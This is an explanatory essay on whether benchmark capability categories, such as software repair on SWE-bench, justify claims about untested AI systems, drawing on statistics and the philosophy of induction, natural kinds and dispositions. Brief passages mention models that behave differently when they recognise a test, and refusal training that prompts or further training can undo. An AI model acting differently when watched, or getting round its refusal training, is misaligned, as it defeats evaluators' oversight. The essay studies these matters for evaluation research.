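# Can benchmark-defined capability categories support claims about untested AI systems?

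## What is being claimed when a benchmark result is extended to an untested system?

People who evaluate AI systems often sort them into capability categories, which are classes of systems said to have the same capability, such as answering graduate-level science questions or repairing software. They usually decide which systems belong by using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used mainly to compare systems. Developers, buyers and regulators also use the categories to make claims about untested cases. They may say that the next model will be able to repair software too, or that a model that failed would have succeeded with better tools. These claims go beyond the test results, and it is hard to know when the results justify them.

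### Benchmarks, holdouts and harnesses

The modern benchmark came out of DARPA, the agency that funds research for the American military. By the late 1980s, DARPA had seen many ambitious AI projects fall short and needed a way to tell whether any of the work was making progress. As Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, it set concrete problems, published data for building models, and scored every model on data that the builders had not seen. This unseen data is called a holdout.

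Each task or question in a benchmark is called an item. In MNIST, an early benchmark, each item is a small grey image of a handwritten digit, and the score is the share of digits that a program names correctly. Items are longer in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software repair benchmark with 500 items, all problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, then edits the code to fix the problem. The repair counts if the edited code passes unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should.

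A language model can't do this without other software, called a harness. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research institute's account of how it runs the test, the harness includes a short prompt, a command line, editing tools, limits on how much text the model may process, and a sealed environment with no network access. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks and grades the results, from the agent harness, which lets the model act, and notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. Here, "harness" refers to both kinds.

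Scores on a holdout can support a conclusion about items outside it. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions: the items are independent of the model (its builders did not train it on them), they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. The law of large numbers then brings the average score on the test close to the average over the population. The first condition has been hard to meet in software repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that test material had entered models' training data. Evaluators violate the same condition more mildly when they adjust their prompts on the items whose score they later report.

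### A repair benchmark with 200 items

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, each a bug report from a public Python project. The harness gives the model a command line, a text editor, a fixed text limit and one attempt per item, and hidden unit tests score each attempt. The publishers put every system that solves at least 70% of the items (140) into the category "can repair software". Model M solves 146, or 73%.

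M meets the rule as written. But the publishers presumably chose that name because they care about repairs in general rather than these 200 bugs in particular. If so, it matters that M's score depends partly on which bugs were sampled. The standard error of the score is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 67% to about 79%, which includes the 70% threshold. A system whose true success rate was exactly 70% would solve 146 or more bugs about one time in five, and a system at 68%, which should be excluded, would do so about one time in thirteen. M's membership is therefore uncertain even before anyone extends the category to an untested system.

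*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). The 67–79% interval is for generalized accuracy. If M produced the same output every time, its accuracy on the fixed 200 items would be 73% with no margin of error. In practice its outputs vary, so a second run might score some items higher or lower, but that uncertainty is smaller. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the population.

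The interval is also too narrow if the items fall into groups of related tasks. Epoch AI counted 2,294 issues in the original, larger SWE-bench, of which 850 come from one project, the web framework Django. A model that is especially good at Django would solve many of those issues, but its successes would be much weaker evidence about other projects than the same number of successes on unrelated issues.

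### Four ways to define the category

The publishers of the repair benchmark used a score threshold. It is the simplest method, and anyone can check the result.

Others start from a named group of tasks. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes how HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, sorts existing benchmarks into scenarios, such as tasks on news text, and reports separate scores for them. The main task in this method is deciding what the name covers, for example whether "software repair" includes Java or security holes that no one has reported yet. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define precisely in advance what they want to measure, such as the ability to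 answer graduate-level science questions, and to state what they leave out. Even a careful definition doesn't establish construct validity, which means that the scores measure what the name suggests.

A category can also rest on a statistical factor. Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a statistician can use these correlations to infer an unobserved variable that accounts for what the scores have in common. The category then consists of every system above some cutoff on that variable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study that builds a price index for AI services, comes close to this when it places 757 models on one capability scale. Checks fixed in advance flagged six of the ten anchors that hold the scale together. Leaving out those six hardly changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it halved the typical estimate of how steeply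 price changes with capability. This is a reason for caution about cutoffs on such a scale, because a cutoff is a claim about levels, and two scales can agree almost perfectly on order while disagreeing about levels.

The remaining method uses task difficulty. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates it with mazes. One can report the percentage of mazes a system solved or the largest maze it reliably solves. The percentage depends on which mazes were in the test, whereas the size limit should stay the same when the mix of mazes changes. For software, difficulty might be the time a skilled developer would need. A system's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate.

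M's score could lead to different results on a new test, depending on which bugs it repaired. Suppose that 150 of the 200 bugs would take a developer less than an hour and the other 50 would take longer. M could have reached 146 by repairing 142 of the short ones and 4 of the long ones, or by repairing 110 and 36. Either way, it scores 73% and falls in the category. On a new test with equal numbers of short and long bugs, M would score about 51% in the first case and about 73% in the second. A difficulty level would have distinguished the two cases, but evaluators would need a measure of difficulty that holds for machines as well as for people. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that question writers gave to a set of science questions and how difficult those questions were for 22 language models.

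### Four kinds of target

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, defines useful terms for this kind of inference. The source is the set of observed cases, the target is the set of cases the claim is about, and a projection is the step from one to the other. A projection is projectible if there is good reason to take that step. Reynolds argues that projectibility is a property of a particular inference and never of a benchmark as such, because the same score may be good evidence about one target and poor evidence about another, and because past results always fit more than one prediction. M's 146 repairs are the source throughout this section, but the targets differ.

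The nearest target is new items of the same kind. The claim would be that M would solve at least 70% of 200 fresh bug reports collected by the same rule. Ordinary statistics covers this if the fresh items really are of the same kind, but that is harder to ensure than it sounds. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss an attempt by Recht and colleagues to rebuild ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by following the original recipe. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, although their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the images were collected, not to researchers having fitted their models to the old test. A drop of that size would put M well below 70%, though a claim that M repairs more bugs than some rival model might still hold.

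A benchmark result can also be extended to the same model under other conditions, for example by claiming that M would have solved at least 160 of the 200 items with a debugger and twice the budget. The items stay the same, but the harness changes. Such changes can have large effects. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools, environments and limits in February 2026 and tested key models again, performance improved significantly. Trying to bring out a system's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training is called elicitation. Conditions can also become more demanding, as when a user needs an agent to work every time. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A token limit may also be part of what a result describes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation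 of AI agents* (2026) observes that if a benchmark explicitly measures one configuration of model, scaffold and budget, its token limit becomes a problem of external validity, meaning whether the result holds outside the test.

Claims about a different model go further. One example is *the developer's next model will solve at least 140 of the 200 items*. Another, about a model that never existed, is *had the developer trained M with half the computation, it would have solved fewer than 140*. M's score is little evidence for either claim without an assumption about how models resemble one another, for instance because they come from one lineage and share training data or a parent model. A claim can also cover every possible model, as an example from sociology shows. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, entrants submitted 160 models that tried to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds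 had turned out, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result for any of the outcomes that Freiesleben and Zezulka list was 0.23. Some researchers asked whether such outcomes are unpredictable. If they are, nobody could have built a model that did much better. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that this claim needs evidence that the models were diverse enough, that there was enough data, and that the survey included the relevant facts.

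The last target is a system that people are using, as in the claim *When a firm's engineers hand M their bug reports, at least 70% of its repairs will go into the product.* Success is now defined differently than in the benchmark, and the bugs, the tools and the people involved are different too. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written repairs for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that had passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of human repairs that had actually gone into the projects. The study shows that passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer are different outcomes, so a category built on the tests doesn't measure whether a maintainer would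 accept a repair. It doesn't show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer usually would.

### Forecasts and counterfactuals

Claims about untested systems also differ in whether events will show them to be right or wrong. A forecast is about a case that its author expects to occur. If someone runs the developer's next model on the 200 items, the result will show whether the forecast that it would pass was right. A counterfactual claim is about what a system would do in a case that no one has observed and that may never occur. METR makes one when it judges it likely that better prompting and elicitation could resolve many of the remaining problems with the rejected repairs. That is a reasonable guess, but no run in the study tests it.

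Some counterfactuals are easy to check. If M is still available, its developer can give it the debugger and the larger budget and count the repairs. Strictly, this tests a new run rather than the old one, and it assumes that nothing else has changed. That assumption is worth checking, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. The version of M trained with half the computation can't be tested unless someone trains it. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from other models and from an explanation of why computation makes a difference.

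A forecast can come true even if the counterfactual that people care about is false. Suppose the 200 repairs leak into the next model's training data. The model passes easily, as forecast, and enters the category. But it might not have passed without the leak, and it might not be able to repair unfamiliar bugs. That matters to an engineer who wants working software, or to an official who attaches safety measures to a capability level, though not to someone who needs only the score.

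M has made 146 repairs and is classed, with some uncertainty, among the systems that "can repair software". People may then make claims about new bugs, better tools, later models and the engineers at a firm. Which of these claims does the category support, and with what further evidence?

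## Why do past results fit more than one prediction?

M's 146 repairs fit the prediction that M can repair bugs in any software equally as well as the prediction that it can repair bugs only in projects like those in the benchmark. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that every set of observations fits many predictions that contradict one another. Choosing between them takes something besides the observations, and philosophers still disagree about what that is.

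### Copper and coins

Goodman came to this problem while studying counterfactual claims, which say what would have happened if things had been different. Some true generalisations support such claims and others don't, as two examples from Lange (1999) show. If it is a law of nature that all copper conducts heat, then a handle made of some other material would have conducted heat had it been copper. But if all the coins in someone's pocket are silver, it doesn't follow that a penny would have been silver had it been in that pocket. Philosophers call the generalisation about copper lawlike and the one about the coins accidental, although both have the form "all A are B" and both may be true without exception.

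Goodman saw that the same difference affects prediction. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to expect other pieces to conduct it, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect the other men to be third sons. The only way to establish an accidental generalisation is to check every case, so such a generalisation cannot support a prediction about an untested system. A forecast about the developer's next model and a claim about M with half the training computation therefore both require a lawlike link between the category and the predicted behaviour.

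### Green and grue

Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the form of a generalisation doesn't reveal whether it is lawlike. An object is grue if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The same emeralds therefore confirm both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald first examined after *t* should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. Neither hypothesis requires any emerald to change colour.

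Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words a speaker starts with. To an English speaker, "grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a time, while "green" seems simple. *Projectibility and Science* (Hatef, 2024) recounts an early proposal based on this kind of difference, in which Rudolf Carnap, a leading theorist of confirmation, separated primitive properties, such as green, from complex ones, such as grue. But suppose "bleen" applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker the definition of "green" would mention a time.

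Hatef points out that Goodman's riddle is about which descriptions to use once we accept that we can reason from the past. David Hume's older problem was what justifies reasoning from the past at all. An evaluator who accepts past scores as a guide still has to decide what those scores predict.

### Two descriptions of the same repairs

Suppose evaluators have run 50 models on the repair benchmark and 30 have passed. All 200 bugs in the benchmark came from popular public repositories, which are online stores of a project's code and its history. Evaluators could say that the 30 models *can repair software*, meaning that they would solve at least 70% of bugs in both public and private code. They could also say that the models *can repair software in popular public repositories, but not elsewhere*. On the evidence so far, both descriptions apply to the same 30 of the 50 models.

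Then a developer releases model N, which solves 150 of the 200 bugs, so both descriptions apply to it too. A firm now gives N 200 bugs from its own private code. Someone who projects the first description will expect N to solve at least 140 of them, while someone who projects the second will expect fewer. The 51 sets of results don't favour either expectation. Reynolds gives a similar case from law, in which a high score could show general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about a supplied text, or recognition of patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every scored item, but they lead to different predictions about a research request that requires a live search for current law and a memo with citations.

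Collecting more bugs from popular public repositories wouldn't help the evaluators choose between the two descriptions, because each new repair would support both equally. If they collected 20,000 and M again solved 73%, the 95% interval for its success rate would narrow from about 6 percentage points either side to about 0.6, but the comparison between the descriptions wouldn't change. Ten bugs from private code would be more useful. A system that can solve 70% of such bugs would have only about a 1% chance of solving three or fewer out of ten, so a result that low would be strong evidence against the broad description.

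The software case is in one way harder than the emerald case, because there are decent reasons to expect a model to do worse on private code, whereas nobody seriously expects blue emeralds. The model's training data probably included the popular projects, and perhaps years of discussion about their bugs. Those projects may also have better documentation and more thorough tests. Choosing the prediction with the simpler wording would give "green" for the emeralds, but here it gives "can repair software", the riskier claim.

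Many other descriptions also fit the past results. If all the items happened to involve bugs that someone had described in clear English, or bugs that needed changes to a single file, the 30 models might be able to repair only bugs of that kind. No one can test every such description, so evaluators have to judge which differences between cases are likely to matter.

### What statistics can guarantee

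Statistical learning theory studies when success on a sample carries over to new cases. One of its basic tools, Hoeffding's inequality, applies when *n* items are independent draws from one population. The chance that a model's observed success rate differs from its true rate by more than ε is then at most 2e^(−2nε²), whatever the model is and however it works. With 200 items, the observed rate will be within 9.6 percentage points of the true one at least 95% of the time, and with 20,000 items it will be within 1 point. The theory also covers picking the best of many models. For 1,000 models, the bound on the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is 1,000 times larger, and the 95% margin that covers all of them at once with 200 items is about 16 points.

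This calculation is a good answer to Goodman for fresh items from the same population, because it doesn't depend on whether "can repair software" is a respectable predicate. But Goodman's riddle is about cases outside the sampled population, where the inequality doesn't apply. Emeralds that no one examines until after *t* had no chance of entering a sample that ended before *t*, just as bugs in private code had no chance of entering a benchmark built from public code. The theory assumes that old and new cases come from one population, and no one can tell from the sample alone whether they do.

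Suppose that 60% of a firm's bugs are just like those in the benchmark, 40% are of a kind it doesn't include, and M's true success rate on benchmark-like bugs is exactly 73%. M will solve about 44% of the firm's bugs if it fails on all of the other kind, and about 84% if it solves them all. Testing M on more benchmark items can't narrow this range. Evaluators need either some results on the other 40% or a reason to think that the two kinds of bug are alike in the ways that affect M's success.

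Scientists sometimes have such a reason, and then they need very little data. Hatef describes how Robert Millikan measured the charge on a fairly small number of oil drops and drew a conclusion about every electron. Erwin Chargaff studied DNA from nine types of organism and proposed a rule about the composition of all DNA. The law of large numbers can't justify conclusions like these. Hatef discusses the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's explanation that small samples are reliable when a population is uniform in the relevant property. For example, one piece of copper is enough to show that copper conducts electricity.

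The closest equivalent to copper in AI is a set of copies of one model. They all have the same weights, the numbers set by training, so tests on one copy are good evidence about another copy that runs in the same way. The 30 models that passed the repair benchmark don't all have the same weights. They all scored above 70% and may have much else in common, but we can't tell what from the score.

### A test for an accidental link

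Call the repair benchmark B, and suppose someone builds a second benchmark, C, from bugs in private code. All 30 models that passed B also pass C. This result supports the broad description much better than another thousand public bugs would. If the 30 were random draws from a fixed population of models, it would also show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in ten of the models that pass B fail C. But the next model won't be a random draw from that population, because developers design each model and may do so with B in mind.

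It therefore helps to ask whether a model trained only to raise its score on B would pass C. Putting a penny in a pocket full of silver coins does not turn it silver, so the generalisation about the pocket is accidental. The test here is similarly to bring a model into the class "passes B" while changing as little else about it as possible. If no model can pass B without being able to trace a fault through unfamiliar code, training for B would have to produce that skill, and the model would probably pass C as well. But if results on B and C matched because all the developers had trained their models on both public and private code, the specialised model could pass B and fail C.

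Training the model on the 200 correct repairs would show little, because most evaluators would try to exclude leaked answers anyway. Training it on thousands of other bugs from popular public repositories would be more informative. If the model then passed B and failed C, the original link must have depended on something else that developers had been doing. If it passed both, the link would have held under one change in training, though it might not hold under another.

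Even after a failure, the link would still be useful as long as developers keep training with both kinds of code. A pass on B would remain a good sign of a pass on C, and a buyer could reasonably use it to predict how the next ordinary model will do. The prediction becomes unreliable when developers have a reason to raise scores on B alone, for instance because customers have begun choosing models by those scores. So the link may be lawlike enough to support a prediction about the next model built in the usual way, but still be accidental as a claim about any model that passes B.

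### Entrenchment

Goodman's solution was to compare how often people have used different predicates to extend observations to new cases. A predicate is a word or phrase that is true or false of things. People have used "green" this way far more often than "grue", so Goodman called "green" well entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman rejects the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. Past use of any other predicate that applies to the same things also counts toward a predicate's entrenchment, so a new word for an old class can already be entrenched.

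A strict version of this rule would stop science from adopting new categories, so Goodman allowed predicates to inherit some entrenchment from related ones. In his example, someone opens many bags of marbles from a stack and finds that the marbles in each bag are all one colour. A single red marble from the next bag is then good evidence that the rest of that bag is red, even though no one has made a prediction about that bag before.

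The main objection to entrenchment is that people can have bad habits of speech. If an inference is proper because its predicates are entrenched in a language, speakers of different languages could properly make incompatible predictions. Hatef sees this as a challenge to the reliability of inductive knowledge. Goodman could answer that language develops as people deal with the world, so very unhelpful predicates tend to drop out of use. That seems plausible for colour words, which people have used for thousands of years, but benchmark categories are only a few years old, so unhelpful ones have had little time to drop out.

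The long record behind the phrase "can repair software" is about human programmers. Employers have often watched an applicant repair a few bugs and correctly expected the applicant to repair others. A model may pass on public code because it has read the same projects many times during training, which is not how job applicants usually pass. To be entrenched in its own right, the category would need a record with AI systems, in which evaluators extended it from public to private code and then checked the result. If ten earlier categories built on public code had all predicted results on private code correctly, they could lend some support to an eleventh.

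Goodman counted the projections people had actually made, so a habit of reading benchmark results broadly would add to entrenchment even if no one had checked the predictions. Reynolds describes entrenchment as a history of *successful* use, which is a safer standard for evaluators because it requires checking the predictions.

### Similarity

Other philosophers have looked for the answer in the things a predicate describes. John Stuart Mill pointed out in the nineteenth century that white things have little in common except their whiteness, whereas people keep discovering new properties that all samples of sulphur share. Philosophers call a category like sulphur a natural kind. If "scores at least 70% on B" is like "white", knowing that a system belongs to the category gives no reason to expect anything else of it.

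Quine (1969) took a projectible predicate to be one that is true of all and only the things of some kind. Green emeralds form a kind because they are similar to one another, and a green emerald and a blue one are less similar even if both are grue. Quine thought evolution had given people a rough sense of which similarities to rely on. He also thought similarity was basic to thought and language but had a dubious scientific standing.

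A capability category would meet Quine's condition if its members were similar in the respects that affect the target. Equal scores don't establish this, because one model can reach 73% almost entirely on short bugs and another can reach it on a mixture. Intuition may not help much either, since two models can write repairs that look alike to a programmer even though one worked out the cause of the fault and the other recognised the project. Hatef argues that science moves from intuitive similarity to theoretical similarity, where a theory determines which resemblances count. For AI systems, that would require a theory of what makes a repair difficult for a model.

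On Quine's account, the things outside a kind need not form a kind themselves, although he allowed exceptions within a limited group, such as humans, where both "male human" and "non-male human" are projectible. A category can therefore support predictions about the systems in it without supporting any about the systems outside it. Of the 20 models that failed B, some may have been unable to find the fault, some may have reached the text limit, and some may have misused the editing tool. The category "can't repair software" includes all of them, but a better editor might help only the last group.

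### Mechanisms and causes

A theory of which similarities count usually refers to underlying properties. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, explains why with an argument he finds in John Locke. Suppose every observed sample of a substance has a certain power because of its microscopic structure. This gives us reason to expect the same power in other samples only if we have reason to think their structure is relevantly similar. If people have drawn the boundaries of the substance arbitrarily, we have no such reason, and therefore no basis for even a guess about the next sample.

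The publishers of the 70% threshold could have chosen 65% or 75%, and a different set of models would then have belonged to the category. There could still be a real difference between most of the models above the line and most of those below it, but someone has to find it. Hatef distinguishes between quarks and money. Physicists' interests helped to form the concept of a quark, but quarks behave the same way regardless of those interests, whereas money exists and functions only because of people's attitudes. Membership in the category is like money, while a model's ability to repair a given bug is more like the behaviour of a quark.

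In Boyd's theory, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, which he called a homeostatic property cluster. The members of an animal species, for example, resemble one another in many ways, with exceptions, because they share ancestors and interbreed. No property has to be present in every member. This suits AI capabilities, because a model may be good at repairs in general and still make a few strange mistakes.

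Good scores on B, C and other repair tests could form such a cluster. Boyd's theory would then require a mechanism that explains why they occur together, and the location of that mechanism would affect which claims the category could support. If the mechanism is inside the models, such as a general fault-tracing procedure that many of them learn in training, the category should support claims about any model that has the procedure. The mechanism could also be in the industry, where developers might keep the scores together by training on similar data and borrowing one another's methods. The cluster would then last as long as they kept doing so, and the model trained only for B would fall outside it.

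A published category can change what developers do. Ian Hacking made a similar objection to treating classifications of people as natural kinds, because people learn how others have classified them and change their behaviour, so the boundaries depend partly on the act of classifying. Boyd accepts that social kinds differ from natural ones in important ways, but replies that when a social kind is useful for explanation and prediction, the causal structure of the world still determines its definition. That seems right, but if the causal structure includes developers who respond to B, evaluators will have to keep checking whether the cluster still exists.

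Rejecting a category just because no one has found its mechanism would also be a mistake. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that Boyd's theory neglects many kinds, though it is becoming the received view. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that something can be a natural kind without being a homeostatic property cluster, and vice versa. In Magnus's view, the clusters have the more modest role of explaining what some natural kinds consist of.

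In *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* (2013), Muhammad Ali Khalidi requires less of a kind than Boyd does. The properties at its core must cause a range of others, but nothing has to hold the core together. For example, physicists know of no mechanism that keeps an electron's mass and charge together, but the two explain how electrons behave in many settings. On this view, the kind would have to be whatever in the models produces the repairs, because a benchmark score is only an effect. If skill at tracing faults is the cause, extra training in that skill should raise a model's results on both public and private code, and damage to it should lower both.

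Boyd and Khalidi both leave it to science to identify kinds, and Hatef considers whether this is circular, since science relies on induction and induction requires projectible predicates from the start. He responds by resting the case for scientific kinds on philosophical arguments for their reality, but concedes that the circularity returns if those arguments are also inductive. Chemists can tolerate this problem because their categories have survived many attempts to refute them. The study of AI capabilities has no comparable stock of well-tested categories.

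Reynolds doesn't require any one of these criteria. Evaluators have to state exactly what they are extending and to which cases, and support usually comes from four sources: samples from the target, deliberate changes to features that might matter, background knowledge about which differences are important, and replication with new tasks or new lineages. A firm can supply a sample of its private code to test the claim that N can repair it, but no sample is available for the claim that M would have failed with half the training computation, so support for that claim has to come from the other three sources.

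## What does it mean to say that a system would succeed?

Anyone who wants to support the claim that M would have failed with half the training computation has to know what would make it true. Philosophers have a standard account of such counterfactual claims, and evaluators can use it if they fill in details that ordinary speech leaves out.

### The closest case

On the account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, "If p had been the case, q would have been the case" is true when q holds in all the closest possible cases in which p holds. Closeness is similarity to the actual case, and it depends on how much weight one gives to different respects of similarity. Kment calls this the received view in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*.

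The claim that M would have solved at least 160 of the 200 items with a debugger is true if M solves at least 160 in all the closest cases. In those cases, M has a debugger, but its weights, the bugs and the text limit stay the same. A case in which someone has also halved the text limit is further away, so a failure there wouldn't make the claim false. Adding a condition to a true counterfactual can therefore produce a false one, and evidence that M would pass with a debugger is not yet evidence that it would pass with a debugger and a smaller text limit.

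"A model ten times larger than M would pass" is harder to interpret. Suppose "larger" refers to the number of weights. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. A developer could therefore keep M's amount of text and use ten times the computation, keep M's computation and use a tenth of the text, or keep M's ratio of text to weights, which would take ten times the text and a hundred times the computation. These three models would probably get different scores. The developer would also have to choose a training method and a harness. The larger model would cost more to run with M's text limit, so keeping to M's budget in dollars would mean giving it less text to work with.

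If some of the closest models pass and others fail, on Lewis's account it is false that the larger model would pass and also false that it would fail. Stalnaker assumed a single closest case, so on his account the claim is neither true nor false when nothing determines which case is closest. More test results can't settle the claim until the speaker says which model they mean.

The theory doesn't settle that choice. Kment uses counterexamples to argue against Lewis's weighting of different similarities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers developed similarity analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, not to say when a particular one is true. A more definite claim would be that a model with ten times as many weights as M, trained by the same method on ten times as much text from the same sources, would solve at least 140 of the 200 items in M's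 harness. That claim might be wrong, but two people who disagreed about it would mean the same thing by it.

### Wires and poisons

Claims about what a system can do now also involve counterfactuals. Philosophers use the term "dispositions" for properties such as being fragile or poisonous. On the simple conditional analysis, an object has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a two-step approach that first specifies the stimulus and the response and then analyses the disposition. For "can repair software", the stimulus might be a bug report in the standard harness, and the response might be an edit that passes the hidden tests.

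The philosopher C. B. Martin's famous counterexample to the simple analysis is a dead wire attached to a device that detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes it live. If a conductor touched the wire, current would flow, so the simple analysis wrongly classes the dead wire as live. Philosophers call the device a fink. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* explains that in a finkish case the stimulus itself may alter the disposition. An AI equivalent would be a harness that trained M on each project just before handing over that project's bugs. M would pass whenever anyone tested it, even if it couldn't have repaired those bugs before that training. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates a similar problem, because testing changes the behaviour that evaluators want to measure.

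A mask blocks a disposition's response without removing the disposition. *Teleological Dispositions* uses Alexander Bird's example of a poison that is still poisonous even though its victim takes an antidote and survives. Lewis revised the simple analysis by requiring the object to keep the underlying property that would produce the response. According to *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, this solves the problem of finks but not masks. The poison keeps its chemical structure throughout, yet the victim survives. Masks are common in evaluations. For example, if the editing tool crashes on long files, M may fail an item that it would solve with a working tool.

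On a parallel analysis of abilities, which goes back to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, anyone who would do something if they tried is able to do it. A standard objection is that someone in a coma might walk if they tried, but can't walk because they can't try. It is also unclear what would count as trying for a language model.

### When a model counts as trying

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin use "model" to mean only the function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every possible next token. They treat the prompt, the rule for choosing a token, the tools and any filters as background conditions. They regard this boundary as largely a convention, and suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every test.

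Harding and Sharadin begin with a view they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do a task if it does it reliably under some set of conditions. This deals with masks, because one set of good conditions is enough, but it also counts coincidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, although the model hasn't added anything. Someone who has memorised which of a hundred vases are genuine Ming can likewise sort those vases perfectly without being able to detect a forgery. Harding and Sharadin also cite McCoy and colleagues, who studied BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. They found that BERT relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and did worse when the shortcuts gave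 the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its output is reliably a success whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying", though they don't assume that models have intentions. To test for trying, evaluators check that the output changes when they alter something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24 in the addition example. They also check that it stays the same when they alter something that doesn't matter, such as replacing "what is" with "what is the sum of". The model instructed to output 57 fails the first check because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. A model can pass both checks and still give wrong answers, so trying to do a task doesn't guarantee success.

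An evaluator using this method runs many items under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that don't count as attempts, and calculates the success rate on the rest for each set. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability.

To apply this to M, evaluators could plant a different fault in the same file and check that M's edit changes. They could then restore the original fault, reword the report and check that the edit stays the same. But M may write slightly different code on every run, so they would need a rule for which edits count as the same. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that in translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves no irrelevant change to make. They also acknowledge that no behavioural test can separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, so evaluators may sometimes have to examine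 a model's internal workings.

Discarding outputs can also change which systems belong to a category. Suppose M counts as trying on 150 of the 200 items and solves 135 of those. Its success rate is 90% by Harding and Sharadin's method, which counts only the 150, but 67.5% by the publishers' rule, which counts all 200. M would then have the ability but miss the 70% threshold. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence weakens as evaluators discard more outputs, and they recommend also reporting how often a model tries when people care about what it will do in practice. A firm using M to repair bugs would care, because the 50 bugs M didn't try to repair would still need repairing.

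The distinction is most useful for models trained to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly reduces how often a model tries, with little effect on how well it does when it tries. The right prompt or a little further training often brings the behaviour back. A content filter masks the model's ability to produce harmful text, so the model and filter together lack an ability that the model alone still has.

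The coma objection applies again if training ensures that no prompt could get the model to try. Most people would then say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment, which requires that the model have an available action that would usually lead to success if the model tried it. They measure availability by how likely the model is to take the action. This seems to give the right answer about a model that never tries, but someone then has to decide how unlikely an action can be before it counts as unavailable.

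Claims that a system *can't* do something are harder to support than claims that it can. Success under one suitable set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, but evaluators can try only some of the possible sets. If M fails under all the ones they try, it might still succeed under another. Supporting a negative claim therefore requires both a record of failures and a reason to think that the evaluators tried the conditions most likely to work.

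### Best conditions and typical conditions

Testing every model with the same prompts and tools may be unfair, because they may suit one model better than another. Harding and Sharadin would compare models by testing each under the conditions that suit it best, as long as it counts as trying under those conditions. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) kept prompts the same across models, partly because it treated prompts as user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do is a separate question from what its users can do with it.

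Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that nobody can interpret a score without a theory of capability, and that most evaluators leave theirs unstated. Reporting average accuracy fits a theory from human testing, in which a score is a true level plus random error. Language models also make errors that don't average out, because a particular wording or setting can push scores consistently up or down. Adapting the theory, Jo and Wilson write the score on item *i* as

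φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

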